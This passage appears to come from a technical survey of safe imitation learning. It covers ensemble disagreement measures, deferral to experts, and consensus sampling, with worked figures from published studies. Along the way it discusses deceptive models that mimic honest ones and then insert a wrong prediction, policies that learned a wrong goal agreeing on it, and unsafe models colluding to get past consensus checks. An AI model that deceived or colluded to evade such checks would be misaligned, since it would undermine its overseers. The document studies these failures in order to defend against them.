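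Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* later addressed the scenario behind Christiano's worry, in which the short program describes a universe where intelligent beings evolve. The beings guess that someone is using their universe to make predictions, so they broadcast data that match what an important world like ours would produce, then insert a wrong prediction at a useful moment. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings must choose which world to copy from some distribution over important worlds. A program that draws from that distribution directly, without the beings, gives the same predictions and should be shorter. Specifying where in the world the data come from also takes as many bits with the beings as without them.

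This reply is persuasive about that program, because it identifies an honest rival that uses the same shortcut. It doesn't settle the value of $\varepsilon/\delta$, which depends on the combined weight of every deceptive model, including ones nobody has thought of. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers the scenario possible but not likely for the AI systems that people will build. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure the ratio, and both $\alpha$ and Kosoy's $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ depend on quantities like it.

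### When the true demonstrator is not on the list

All the guarantees so far assume realizability. Suppose the operator opens the relief valve above 50 bar, except when someone is working on the pipe below it. The learner considers only pressure-threshold rules and has never seen a worker there. It has narrowed the threshold to between 49 and 51 bar. At 70 bar, with a worker on the pipe, every remaining rule predicts that the operator would open the valve, so the learner opens it without asking.

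If the true rule is missing from the list, choosing more cautiously among the listed rules doesn't help, because the learner can't check whether the missing rule disagrees with them. Li and colleagues require their limit on the number of "I don't know" answers to hold even in this case, but they no longer require the other answers to be accurate. The learner may notice that the true rule is missing, but only after its observations have eliminated every rule on the list.

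If a list of probabilistic models omits the true one, every model on it is wrong about something, so posterior weights depend partly on which subjects happen to come up. A model that correctly predicts that the operator will never open a certain valve may drop out of the top set because it is bad at predicting how the operator fills in reports. The models that replace it may all be wrong about the valve. The guarantee that the true model stays in the top set doesn't apply here, because it requires the true model to be on the list.

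A weaker guarantee is available without realizability. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, show that under certain conditions a learner that can abstain will match the best rule in its class wherever it answers. That is useful if the best rule is good enough, but in the valve example the best rule is still a threshold. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think it plausible that if the best available approximation of the demonstrator rarely causes a certain disaster, their imitator will rarely cause it either, but they do not prove it. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) returns to version spaces with inserted inputs and again assumes that the true rule is in the class.

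### Making it practical

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda point out that the imitator is computable if its candidate models are all the programs that run in linear time, but nobody could compare that many programs in practice. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues still called it an open question how to approximate the imitator with a reasonable amount of computation. Training a neural network produces only one model, without the other plausible models that the imitator needs to compare.

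Sometimes a learner can check for unanimity without listing the candidates. For straight-line rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener fit the training data together with the new case, once with each possible label. If some line fits each time, the remaining rules disagree and the learner abstains. This takes two quick calculations, even though there are infinitely many possible lines. The same test would fail for a large neural network, which can usually fit either label, because it would find disagreement almost everywhere. To address this, one of Kosoy's suggestions in the forum discussion is to train one network normally and another to give the opposite prediction, then compare how long each took to train or how large its weights are. The suggestion assumes that an answer that is much harder to learn is less plausible. Kosoy offered it as a direction for research, without a guarantee that the comparison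 would track the posterior weights.

Kosoy also suggested training a population of networks from different random starting points and checking how well they agree. Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the idea of deceptive models, doubted that this would produce the variety the imitator needs, because networks trained by the same process tend to behave alike. Cohen and colleagues call an ensemble a possible step in the right direction, but they hesitate to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant possibilities.

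## Measuring disagreement in an ensemble of neural policies

A designer who can't list every plausible model of the demonstrator can train a handful of neural networks and treat them as a sample of the plausible ones. The members of this ensemble usually share an architecture but differ in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Many designers also train each member on its own bootstrap sample, which is drawn at random with replacement from the demonstrations and contains the same number of examples as the original set. Some examples appear more than once in a sample, and about 37% don't appear at all.

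The networks in an ensemble should agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, train five networks for 2,000 passes through the data without the usual early stopping, so that each one fits the demonstrations closely but extrapolates from them differently.

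### From several outputs to one number

If the action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, the usual measure is the variance of the members' proposals. For $K$ members that propose $a_1, \dots, a_K$ in situation $s$, with average $\bar a$,

$$\sigma^2(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(a_k(s) - \bar a(s)\big)^2$$

If five members propose turns of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 degrees, the variance of their proposals is 0.4. If four propose 10 degrees to the right and the fifth proposes 40 degrees to the left, the variance is 400.

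If the policy chooses from a list of actions, each member gives a probability to every action, and the standard measure uses entropy. Entropy is 0 bits for a certain choice and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Disagreement is the entropy of the members' average, $\bar\pi$, minus the average of their entropies:

$$D(s) = H\big(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H\big(\pi_k(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

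This equals the average KL divergence from each member to $\bar\pi$. Three cases, each with two members and two actions, A and B, show how it behaves.

| Member 1 (A / B) | Member 2 (A / B) | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 98% / 2% | 98% / 2% | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits | 0 |

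When both members give two actions 50/50, their predictions agree that the choice is random, like which way the next person will walk around a table. When each puts all its probability on a different action, all of the uncertainty is epistemic. The entropy of the average is 1 bit in both cases, so a designer who looks only at the combined policy can't tell them apart.

Agreement on a wrong action is the case that matters for detecting wrong goals. Suppose that A is the wrong action in the bottom row. Both members give A a probability close to 1, and their disagreement is zero. CoinRun agents that all run past the moved coin would also agree, and their outputs would not reveal the mistake.

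Other measures differ in how they treat rare actions. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) uses the variance of the probabilities that members assign to an action. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) uses the variance of their logarithms. If one member assigns an action 60% and another assigns it 40%, the variance of the probabilities is 0.01 and the variance of their logarithms is 0.04. If they assign it 1% and 0.01%, the first measure falls to about 0.00002 and the second rises to 5.3. The logarithmic measure is therefore better for detecting disagreement about whether a disaster is unlikely or almost impossible. Both measures are zero in the bottom row of the table.

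Variance can be misleading when there are several good actions. A network trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of the demonstrated actions. If half of the demonstrators steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, every member of the ensemble may propose the same action, going straight ahead. Policies that can represent both routes have the opposite problem. Their outputs may differ simply because several actions are valid, as Petrazzini and Antonelo note.

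### Turning the members into one action

An ensemble also needs a rule for acting. Suppose there are four members, three certain of action A and one certain of action B. The common rules give very different results:

| Rule | Takes A | Takes B | Asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the probabilities | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| Highest probability for each action, rescaled to add up to 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
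| Lowest probability for each action, with the rest spent on asking | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use the bottom rule for their imitator. It is the most cautious, because a single dissenting member can block an action. But if all four members give 98% probability to the same wrong action, every rule in the table takes that action at least 98% of the time, so the choice of rule makes almost no difference when all members share a mistake.

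Averaging is riskier for continuous actions than for discrete ones. If four members propose 10 degrees right and one proposes 40 degrees left, the average is straight ahead, which no member proposed.

Members can also score complete plans, which allows the ensemble to choose a compromise. Suppose three members score two plans by the logarithm of the probability that the expert would choose them. Plan X gets −1, −1 and −7, and plan Y gets −4 from all three. Two members prefer X, which also has the higher average (−3) and the higher best score (−1). The worst-case rule chooses Y because its lowest score is −4, while X's is −7. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average can favor either plan. The scores for X have a variance of 8 and those for Y have none, so Y wins if the penalty is more than 0.125 per unit of variance.

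Sometimes the best action is one that no member of the ensemble would take. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, prove this with a small example. An agent without memory is in one of two equally likely environments. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, another gives the reverse, and staying put gives 0. A member trained for either environment always takes the action that gives 1 there. Both actions average −0.5, so the agent should stay put, but no mixture of the members' choices does that. A cautious default may therefore have to come from outside the ensemble.

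### Letting the learner act only where it is familiar

An early system built on this kind of disagreement was a training method for robots. It extends DAgger, in which a novice policy and an expert share control over several rounds. The expert labels the situations they reach with the correct action, and the novice then retrains on all the labels so far. The novice has to act some of the time, or it will never see the situations that its own mistakes lead to. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, made the novice an ensemble and let it act only if it passed two tests:

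$$\sigma^2(s) \le \chi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \big\|\bar a(s) - a_{\text{expert}}(s)\big\|^2 \le \tau$$

They call the first test the doubt rule and the second the discrepancy rule.

The pendulum-balancing experiment compared the rules using ten trained networks, with thresholds set so that both rules let the novice act in the same share of situations. The doubt rule let it act mostly near situations the expert had already labelled. The discrepancy rule also let it act in scattered places, some dangerous, where it matched the expert by chance. On a simulated running robot, with five networks, the doubt rule produced a better novice for the same loss of performance during training.

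In both experiments, the task stayed the same but the states shifted towards ones the expert rarely visits. The doubt rule works as a safety test only if unfamiliar states are the dangerous ones. Menda and colleagues admit that they treat unfamiliar and dangerous states as equivalent, and that this fails where the expert often has to pass close to danger. The rule can also miss a bad action that the novice has learned in a familiar state, so they keep the comparison with the expert.

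### Training a policy to avoid disagreement

Brantley and colleagues use disagreement as a penalty during training, so the policy doesn't have to consult an expert again. They first train an ensemble on bootstrap samples of the demonstrations. They then train a separate policy by alternating between imitation of the demonstrations and reinforcement learning. The reward is +1 where the ensemble's disagreement is below a threshold and −1 where it is above. The threshold is a high percentile of the ensemble's disagreement on the demonstrations. A threshold at the 98th percentile, for example, penalizes 2% of the demonstrator's own actions.

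The reason for the penalty is that small mistakes compound. A policy that copies an expert with an error of $\varepsilon$ per step can lose up to $\varepsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps, because one early mistake can leave it lost for the rest of the episode. Brantley and colleagues prove that their method loses at most $3u\kappa\varepsilon T$, where $u$ limits the cost of a single wrong action and

$$\kappa = \min_{U} \frac{\alpha(U)}{\beta(U)}$$

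Here $U$ is any set of states. The numerator is the largest factor by which some policy could visit a state in $U$ more often than the expert does. The denominator is the smallest variance among the members' action probabilities anywhere outside $U$. With 500 steps, an error of 0.0001, $u = 1$ and $\kappa = 12$, the bound falls from 25 to 1.8.

The value of 12 comes from an example with three states, one of which the expert never visits. Brantley and colleagues draw the ensemble members from an exact Bayesian posterior, so in the unvisited state each member's probability for an action is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with variance 1/12. Separately trained neural networks may not vary this much. If all members agree in a state that policies can reach but the expert never visits, $\kappa$ is infinite and the theorem gives no protection. The guarantee depends on members disagreeing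 outside the expert's data, an assumption that is in question when they may have learned wrong goals.

In six Atari games, the method usually did better than plain copying and often matched the expert after a few demonstrations. In six simulated control tasks, it mostly did about as well as copying but clearly better on a two-legged walker. Again, the shift came from the policy drifting away from the demonstrated states during the same task. *Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)* (Ford, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) later replaced the method's two-valued reward with one that varies smoothly with disagreement and averages zero.

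Petrazzini and Antonelo tested the original method on a harder problem, a racing game that the policy plays from images, with continuous steering and braking. They compared two kinds of learner and two demonstrators, one whose commands were often clipped at the limits of the controls and one whose commands stayed within them. The table gives the average score of the better learner in each setting over 100 new tracks. A score of 900 counts as solving the game.

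| Demonstrations | Copying only | Best checkpoint with the penalty | End of training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, clipped | 216 | 348 | 143 |
| 20, clipped | 758 | 802 | 241 |
| 1, within limits | 161 | 341 | 184 |
| 20, within limits | 794 | 738 | 267 |

With one demonstration, the penalty raised the score by 61% or 112%, depending on the setting. With 20, it raised the score by 6% in one setting and lowered it by 7% in the other. These figures come from the best checkpoint, which the researchers picked using the game's true score. A designer without a trustworthy reward couldn't do that. Policies trained to the end were far worse in most settings, and larger ensembles and wider networks did not prevent the decline. Each configuration had only one main training run, so the differences between settings are uncertain.

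The disagreement signal often failed. With one kind of learner, disagreement stayed below the threshold for most of the early steps, even when the car was doing badly or had left the track, so the policy kept earning +1. This may be partly because the measure, $a^\top \Sigma(s)\, a$, multiplies the spread among members by the learner's own action, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the members' proposals. A car that neither steers nor touches the pedals gets a disagreement of zero, however much the members differ. Yet a car that has left the track should be easier to detect than one pursuing a subtle proxy goal, because it is in an obviously unfamiliar place, where an ensemble should work best.

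### Driving on unfamiliar roads

Filos and colleagues tested disagreement under a larger shift. Each member of their ensemble learned from a simulator's autopilot in one town and estimated how likely the autopilot would be to follow a given path. The car searched for a path that led to the destination and scored well under the whole ensemble. They tested it on sharp or unusual turns, hills and roundabouts, none of which appeared in training. The table shows how often the car reached its destination without breaking a traffic rule or having an accident.

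| Rule for combining the members | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model only | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Best case | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| Average | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Worst case | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

The average and worst-case rules both did better than a single model on all three kinds of road. Their standard errors were 6 to 14 percentage points, so the results don't show which of the two is better. On roundabouts, relying on the most optimistic member did worse than using a single model, and even the worst-case rule failed on more than half of the trips.

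Filos and colleagues also tested whether disagreement could warn of a crash. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and examined the uncertainty four seconds beforehand. The variance among ensemble members helped predict the crashes, while a single model's estimate of how likely the expert was to take its path did not. This is good evidence that disagreement can appear before the harm is done. However, the test concerned unfamiliar roads, and a separate navigation system supplied the destination, so the ensemble had no opportunity to learn the wrong one.

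### Exploring where the members disagree

Ghosh and colleagues started from a different problem, the poor performance of game-playing agents on new levels. After training on a limited number of levels, many possible environments remain consistent with what an agent has seen. They argue that it should act as if someone had secretly picked one of these environments, a problem they call the epistemic POMDP. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything relevant.)

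One example is an agent that has to guess what an image shows and can keep guessing until it is right. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning repeats a wrong first guess forever, because its first guess was always correct on the training images. It would do better to try the labels in order of likelihood. If it can't remember its earlier guesses, it should guess at random, choosing each label in proportion to the square root of the probability that the label is correct. With two labels at 80% and 20%, it should guess the more likely one two-thirds of the time.

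LEEP is a practical method that trains four policies on overlapping bootstrap samples of the training levels. Each policy maximizes the ordinary reward minus a penalty for its KL divergence from a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any member gives each action, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. In tests on four games from Procgen, the suite that includes CoinRun, each game had 200 training levels. On unseen levels, LEEP beat a standard agent in three of the games and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game, averaging the probabilities instead of taking the highest gave worse results, as did training the ensemble without the penalty.

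LEEP is a poor model for caution, even though it also combines an ensemble of policies. Its combination rule keeps every action to which any member gives high probability, which makes sense in a maze where a wrong turn only wastes time. Its penalty also pushes members towards agreement, so their disagreement would probably be a weaker warning signal.

*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) introduces ExpGen, which takes the ensemble's action when the members agree and otherwise switches to a policy trained only to visit as many different states as possible. It returns to the ensemble once exploration brings the agent to a place where the members agree again. The exploration policy transfers well to new levels. In the maze game, with 200 training levels, its performance fell by only 1.7% on unseen levels, compared with 38.8% for a policy trained on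 the reward. ExpGen solved 83% of unseen mazes, up from 66% for the best earlier method, and 74% of levels in Heist, a game about collecting keys.

The test levels were new, but the goal was the same as in training, so members that agreed probably knew the way to it. In a maze where the cheese had moved, members that had all learned to go to the top-right corner could agree at every junction, and ExpGen would then never start exploring. Exploring is also dangerous in a chemical plant, where deferring to a person or falling back on a safe default would be better.

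### Robots and language models since 2025

Recent robot systems, including the SAFE-CHEM laboratory robot, still use much the same measures. *CubeDAgger* (2025), an interactive method for teaching robots, uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline and writes EnsembleDAgger's two tests as limits on the standard deviation and on the distance from the expert's action. The expert supplies an action at every step, which avoids waiting for a person to react.

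The extra computation and storage are a bigger obstacle for large models. An ensemble of five needs five training runs, five sets of stored weights and five calculations for every decision. Dropout is a substitute that needs less training and storage. It randomly switches off parts of a single network, so repeated runs give different outputs. Brantley and colleagues found that it worked well in place of their ensemble.

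To measure disagreement between language models in the sense of the formula above, a designer needs different models, or at least different versions of one model, and has to compare the probabilities they give to the same action in the same situation. Sampling several answers from one model and counting how often they match measures the entropy of a single policy, so it can't separate a choice that is random from one that the model hasn't learned. Ten matching answers show only that the model gives that answer consistently. For agents that use tools, comparing the text alone can mislead, since two members may word the same action differently.

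### How closely an ensemble resembles a Bayesian posterior

The argument for using an ensemble is that it approximates the Bayesian imitator's weighted average over candidate models $\nu$. If the members were independent random draws from the posterior, a plain average over the members would approximate the same prediction:

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu \mid \text{data})\,\nu(a \mid s) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(a \mid s)$$

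On simple problems the resemblance can be good. Menda and colleagues compared several methods of estimating uncertainty on a wavy curve with only eight known points. They used a Gaussian process as the standard, which computes its uncertainty from how far a new input is from the known ones. The uncertainty from ensembles of ten networks resembled the standard more closely than the uncertainty from dropout did. However, the researchers had rescaled every method's uncertainty to the same total, so the comparison shows that the ensembles were uncertain in roughly the right places, but not that they were uncertain enough.

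Even perfect random draws from the posterior would often miss unlikely possibilities. If the intended goal had a posterior weight of 5% and a proxy goal had the other 95%, five independent draws would all have the proxy goal 77% of the time. If the intended goal had a weight of 1%, a designer would need about 300 members to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. The imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda propose explicitly tracks each model's weight, so a model with 1% of the weight can still trigger a question. They note that the experiments with ensembles and other ways of deciding when to ask an expert all took place in environments that restart, where one missed possibility isn't fatal.

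The members of an ensemble share the inductive biases of their training, so they are not random draws from a posterior. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) compared ensembles with other measures of uncertainty in networks that predict airflow and car crashes. They point out that an ensemble never directly compares a new input with the training data, so an unfamiliar input raises its uncertainty only if the members respond differently. If the members have converged on similar solutions, their predictions will differ little even when they are wrong. On the one dataset where the researchers compared all the methods, rescaling the uncertainty on held-out cases gave intervals that contained the truth about as often as they should, but only for inputs of the same kind as those in training. They warn that the correction may not carry over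 to other kinds of input.

Bootstrap sampling helps detect behaviour that rests on very few demonstrations. If a policy's behaviour in some situation depends on a single demonstration, about 37% of the ensemble members will have been trained without it, and they may well disagree with the rest. Bootstrap sampling doesn't help when all the demonstrations are ambiguous in the same way. For instance, any bootstrap sample of the original CoinRun levels still has the coin at the right-hand end of every level.

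## Abstaining, asking for help and falling back

When ensemble members disagree, a system can abstain, defer to an expert, or fall back on a default action that its designers chose in advance, such as pulling over or shutting down a process. The right choice depends on what happens while nobody acts. For example, a chatbot can leave a question unanswered for an hour, but a self-driving car on a motorway can't stop steering for even a few seconds.

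The designers also have to decide how much disagreement is too much. Suppose a wrong action costs $C$ and a request for help costs $c$. In a given situation, the system would be wrong with probability $p$ and the expert with probability $e$. Asking is worthwhile when

$$(p - e)\,C > c$$

If an error is 100 times as bad as a request for help and the expert is always right, the system should ask whenever its chance of error is above 1%. If the expert is wrong 5% of the time, the system should ask only when that chance is above 6%. Designers rarely know the chance of error, so they set a threshold on disagreement and hope that disagreement rises with the chance of error.

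### Comparing warning signals at equal request rates

Almost any warning signal can prevent most errors if the system asks for help often enough. A fair comparison therefore holds the number of requests fixed. In selective prediction, the study of predictors that may abstain, coverage is the share of cases that the system handles itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) summarizes the curve by the area under it, where $R_{(i)}$ is the error rate on the $i$ most confident of $N$ cases:

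$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)}$$

Suppose a system makes ten decisions, two of them wrong, and ranks all ten from least to most disagreement. The table shows its error rate on the decisions it keeps if the errors rank eighth and tenth, on average if the ranking is random, and if the errors rank first and second.

| Coverage | Errors rank 8th and 10th | Random ranking | Errors rank 1st and 2nd |
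|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 11% | 20% | 22% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 40% |
| Area under the curve | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The middle column shows what happens when cases are referred at random, which is the baseline that *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, uses to judge a warning signal. Random referral leaves the error rate on the remaining cases unchanged, so the curve is flat. The last column shows the risk of an ensemble whose members have all learned the same wrong goal. They agree on their worst decisions, so each request for help removes a good decision and raises the error rate among the rest.

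A single number for the whole curve can hide the risk at the coverage a user needs. A clinic that can review only a fifth of its cases, for example, needs to know the risk at 80% coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific reasoning, therefore also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that the area under the curve can change appreciably when researchers pool the results of several separately calibrated models instead of averaging their areas. A designer can also set an acceptable error rate and use held-out data to choose a threshold that meets it with high probability. That guarantee holds only for new cases that resemble the held-out ones, so it doesn't cover the unfamiliar cases in which goal misgeneralization appears.

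### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a way to abstain that comes with a guarantee. They are concerned with harms that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a security flaw buried in a long program. They assume that at least $s$ out of $k$ models are safe, but that nobody knows which ones. Each model must be able to produce outputs and to report how likely it was to produce any given output. The algorithm then runs as follows:

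1. Choose one of the $k$ models at random and let it produce an output $y$.
2. Look up the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to $y$, and sort these from smallest, $p_{(1)}(y)$, to largest, $p_{(k)}(y)$.
3. Return $y$ with the probability below, which is the mean of the $s$ smallest probabilities divided by the mean of all $k$.
4. If the algorithm rejects $y$, start again. Abstain after $R$ rejections.

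$$\text{acceptance probability} = \frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)}$$

In an example with three models, two of them safe, suppose the models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.001 and 0.001 to an output. The two smallest average 0.001 and all three average about 0.301, so the algorithm accepts the output about 0.3% of the time. If they assign 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02 to another output, the averages are 0.025 and 0.03, and the algorithm accepts it 83% of the time. If all three assign the same probability to an output, the algorithm always accepts it, even if it is harmful.

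The guarantee has a short proof. The chance that a round produces $y$ is the mean of all $k$ probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that mean, so the chance that a round returns $y$ is the mean of the $s$ smallest probabilities. This can't exceed the mean over any particular group $S$ of $s$ models, including the safe ones. Now let $U$ be any set of harmful outputs. Adding up over $U$, the chance that one round returns something harmful is at most the average risk of the models in $S$. There are at most $R$ rounds, so

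$$\Pr(\text{output in } U) \;\le\; R \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i \in S} p_i(U)$$

If two of the three models are safe and each produces a harmful output one time in a million, ten rounds return a harmful output at most ten times in a million, whatever the third model does. Like the quantilizer's guarantee, this guarantee doesn't require a definition of harm. It amounts to a ratio cap of $R$ relative to the average of the safe models, even though nobody can identify which models are safe.

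With $s = 1$ and $R = 1$, the algorithm follows the same lowest-probability rule as the Bayesian imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, but it abstains when the imitator would ask for help.

How often the algorithm abstains depends on the overlap between the safe models:

$$\Delta = \sum_y \min_{i \in S} p_i(y)$$

The overlap $\Delta$ is 1 if the safe models are identical and 0 if they have no possible output in common. Let $Z$ be the chance that a round returns an output. The algorithm abstains after $R$ rounds with probability $(1-Z)^R$, and Kalai and colleagues prove that $Z$ is at least $\Delta/s$ when more than half of the models are safe. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the probability of abstaining is at most $0.9^R$, which is 35% after ten rounds and less than 1% after 44.

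Extra rounds raise the risk less than the bound suggests. Every round draws from the same distribution, so the risk can't exceed $1/Z$ times the safe models' average. If $Z$ is 0.1, the multiplier is at most 10, even with 44 rounds. Kalai and colleagues also prove that any other rule must either abstain more often or have a larger worst-case multiplier.

### Thirty image prompts

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 short image prompts with three sources, one of which was unsafe. The other two generated ordinary images with the same open image model. The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals.

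| Method | Abstained | Returned an unsafe image |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a source at random | 0% (0–12%) | 33% (17–53%) |
| Consensus sampling, 1 round | 37% (20–56%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, 2 rounds | 23% (10–42%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, 3 rounds | 10% (2–27%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, 4 rounds | 0% (0–12%) | 0% (0–12%) |

Thirty prompts are too few to rule out an unsafe rate of several percent. The test was also about as easy as possible. The two ordinary sources had the same distribution, so they overlapped completely, and the unsafe source put all its probability on a single image that the others were very unlikely to produce. Here $Z$ is one half, so the abstention rates should in theory be 50%, 25%, 12.5% and about 6%. The observed rates fit this, and the lack of abstentions at four rounds is probably luck. Kalai and colleagues present the experiment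 as a sanity check, which seems right.

A larger synthetic test, with 20,000 trials per setting, varied how often the safe sources produced a harmful output by chance. Consensus sampling suppressed harmful outputs much more strongly when the safe sources rarely produced them than when they did so half the time, because it has little basis for rejecting outputs that the safe sources often produce.

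### Long outputs rarely overlap

Two models can give each word similar probabilities and still have almost no overlap on a whole document. Suppose a text contains a series of independent choices between two equally good words, and one model picks the first word 60% of the time while the other picks the second 60% of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 for one choice, about 0.04 for 100 choices and less than one in a billion for 1,000. With 1,000 choices, the algorithm would abstain nearly every time unless the designers allowed billions of rounds.

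Real models may do somewhat better, because their choices aren't independent. If the first half of a text uses one punctuation style, a model will tend to continue it, even if it would have started with another. But Kalai and colleagues point to earlier experiments on copyright protection that found little overlap even between models trained by the same method. They suggest letting large models supply short hints to a small trusted model, which then writes the answer, so that the outputs come from a common distribution. They also suggest multiplying the acceptance probability by $2^L$, capped at 1. This makes abstention much rarer but weakens the risk bound by the same factor.

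Overlap is less of a problem for short, constrained outputs such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. The same is true of a policy that chooses among a few moves at each step, so the algorithm may suit a game-playing agent or a plant controller better than an essay writer. However, the guarantee covers only one decision. If the safe models take a disastrous action one time in a million and $R$ is 4, the bound on the chance of disaster rises to 0.4% over 1,000 decisions. The guarantee also does not cover a disaster that builds up from individually harmless actions, like the turns of the pressure dial.

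### Removing the abstentions

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful. Its alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, runs the same $R$ rounds but always returns an output. If every round fails, it keeps up to $s$ of the rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. It then returns the one whose $k-s$ highest probabilities across the models have the largest sum.

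This can reverse the original decision. In the earlier example with three models and two rounds, the algorithm might reject both the output with probabilities 0.9, 0.001 and 0.001 and the one with 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. Both remain candidates, so the final step compares 0.9 with 0.04 and returns the output that only one model favours.

The new risk bound has an extra term for this fallback. If $\mu(U)$ is the safe models' average risk and $\rho(U)$ is the chance that the fallback returns something harmful, then

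$$\Pr(\text{output in } U) \;\le\; R\,\mu(U) + (1-Z)^R \rho(U)$$

The paper treats the last term as negligible because $Z$ is above zero and $R$ can grow. But for long text, $Z$ may be one in a billion, so $(1-Z)^R$ is still almost exactly 1 after 100 rounds. The bound is then no better than whatever the fallback does.

In the paper's experiments, the main measure is the "safe rate", the share of requests that end with a response from a safe model. An abstention counts against it. Separating abstentions from responses by unsafe models gives a different picture:

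| | Safe model | Abstained | Unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling, minority unsafe | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Reliable version, minority unsafe | 83% | 0 | 17% |
| Consensus sampling, unsafe models collude | 1% | 83% | 16% |
| Reliable version, unsafe models collude | 68% | 0 | 32% |

The reliable version chose safe models for a larger share of the responses it gave, especially under collusion, but the number of responses from unsafe models about doubled in both settings. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad an abstention is compared with a harmful response. Counting responses from unsafe models is also an imperfect measure of harm, because such a response may be harmless, and consensus sampling tends to accept one only if other models could plausibly have produced it.

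### Sharing control during a task

An agent that asks for help partway through a task changes the situations it faces next, and it may need to take control back later. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) calls training methods that consult the expert selectively, such as EnsembleDAgger, conditional expert control. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies the equivalent problem after training, which it calls yielding and requesting control (YRC).

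A novice has mastered the training tasks but now faces unfamiliar ones, which an expert can do. At each step, a coordination policy decides whether the novice or the expert acts, based on the current situation and the novice's internal state. This policy is difficult to design because designers have only the novice and the training tasks to work with.

Each step the expert takes lowers the score by a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, the novice earns 4 alone, and a coordination policy earns 8 by using the expert for 20 steps. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the coordination policy scores $8 - 20 \times 0.05 = 7$ and constant use of the expert scores 5. Constant use of the expert is best at $\alpha = 0$ but scores zero at $\alpha = 1$. Danesh and colleagues calculate the score at several values of $\alpha$ and use the area under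 the resulting curve, so a method can't win by doing well at only one value of $\alpha$.

Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, compares 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid worlds, 11 Procgen games and five robot tasks. Some methods ask for help when the novice's action probabilities are too even, while others use a detector trained to recognize unfamiliar inputs. To set the thresholds without the real expert, the researchers trained a deliberately weak novice on a few of the training tasks and used the original novice as the expert.

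No method was the best in more than three of the 19 environments. In several environments, asking for help at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods. Random requests give a flat risk–coverage curve, so the warning signals those methods used there performed worse than no signal. Simple measures based on the novice's action probabilities clearly beat the detector of unfamiliar inputs in ten environments.

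The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a coordination policy with full access to the expert and the new tasks. This oracle shows what is possible, though it isn't a legitimate solution, and the other methods often fell far short of it. Better thresholds would not have closed the gap in most environments. Generating candidate policies the oracle's way gave substantial gains in ten environments, which suggests that a single threshold on a single signal is too crude. In 15 environments, the oracle also did better when it could see the situation itself as well as the novice's internal state. A network trained to act alone may therefore contain little usable information about when it needs help.

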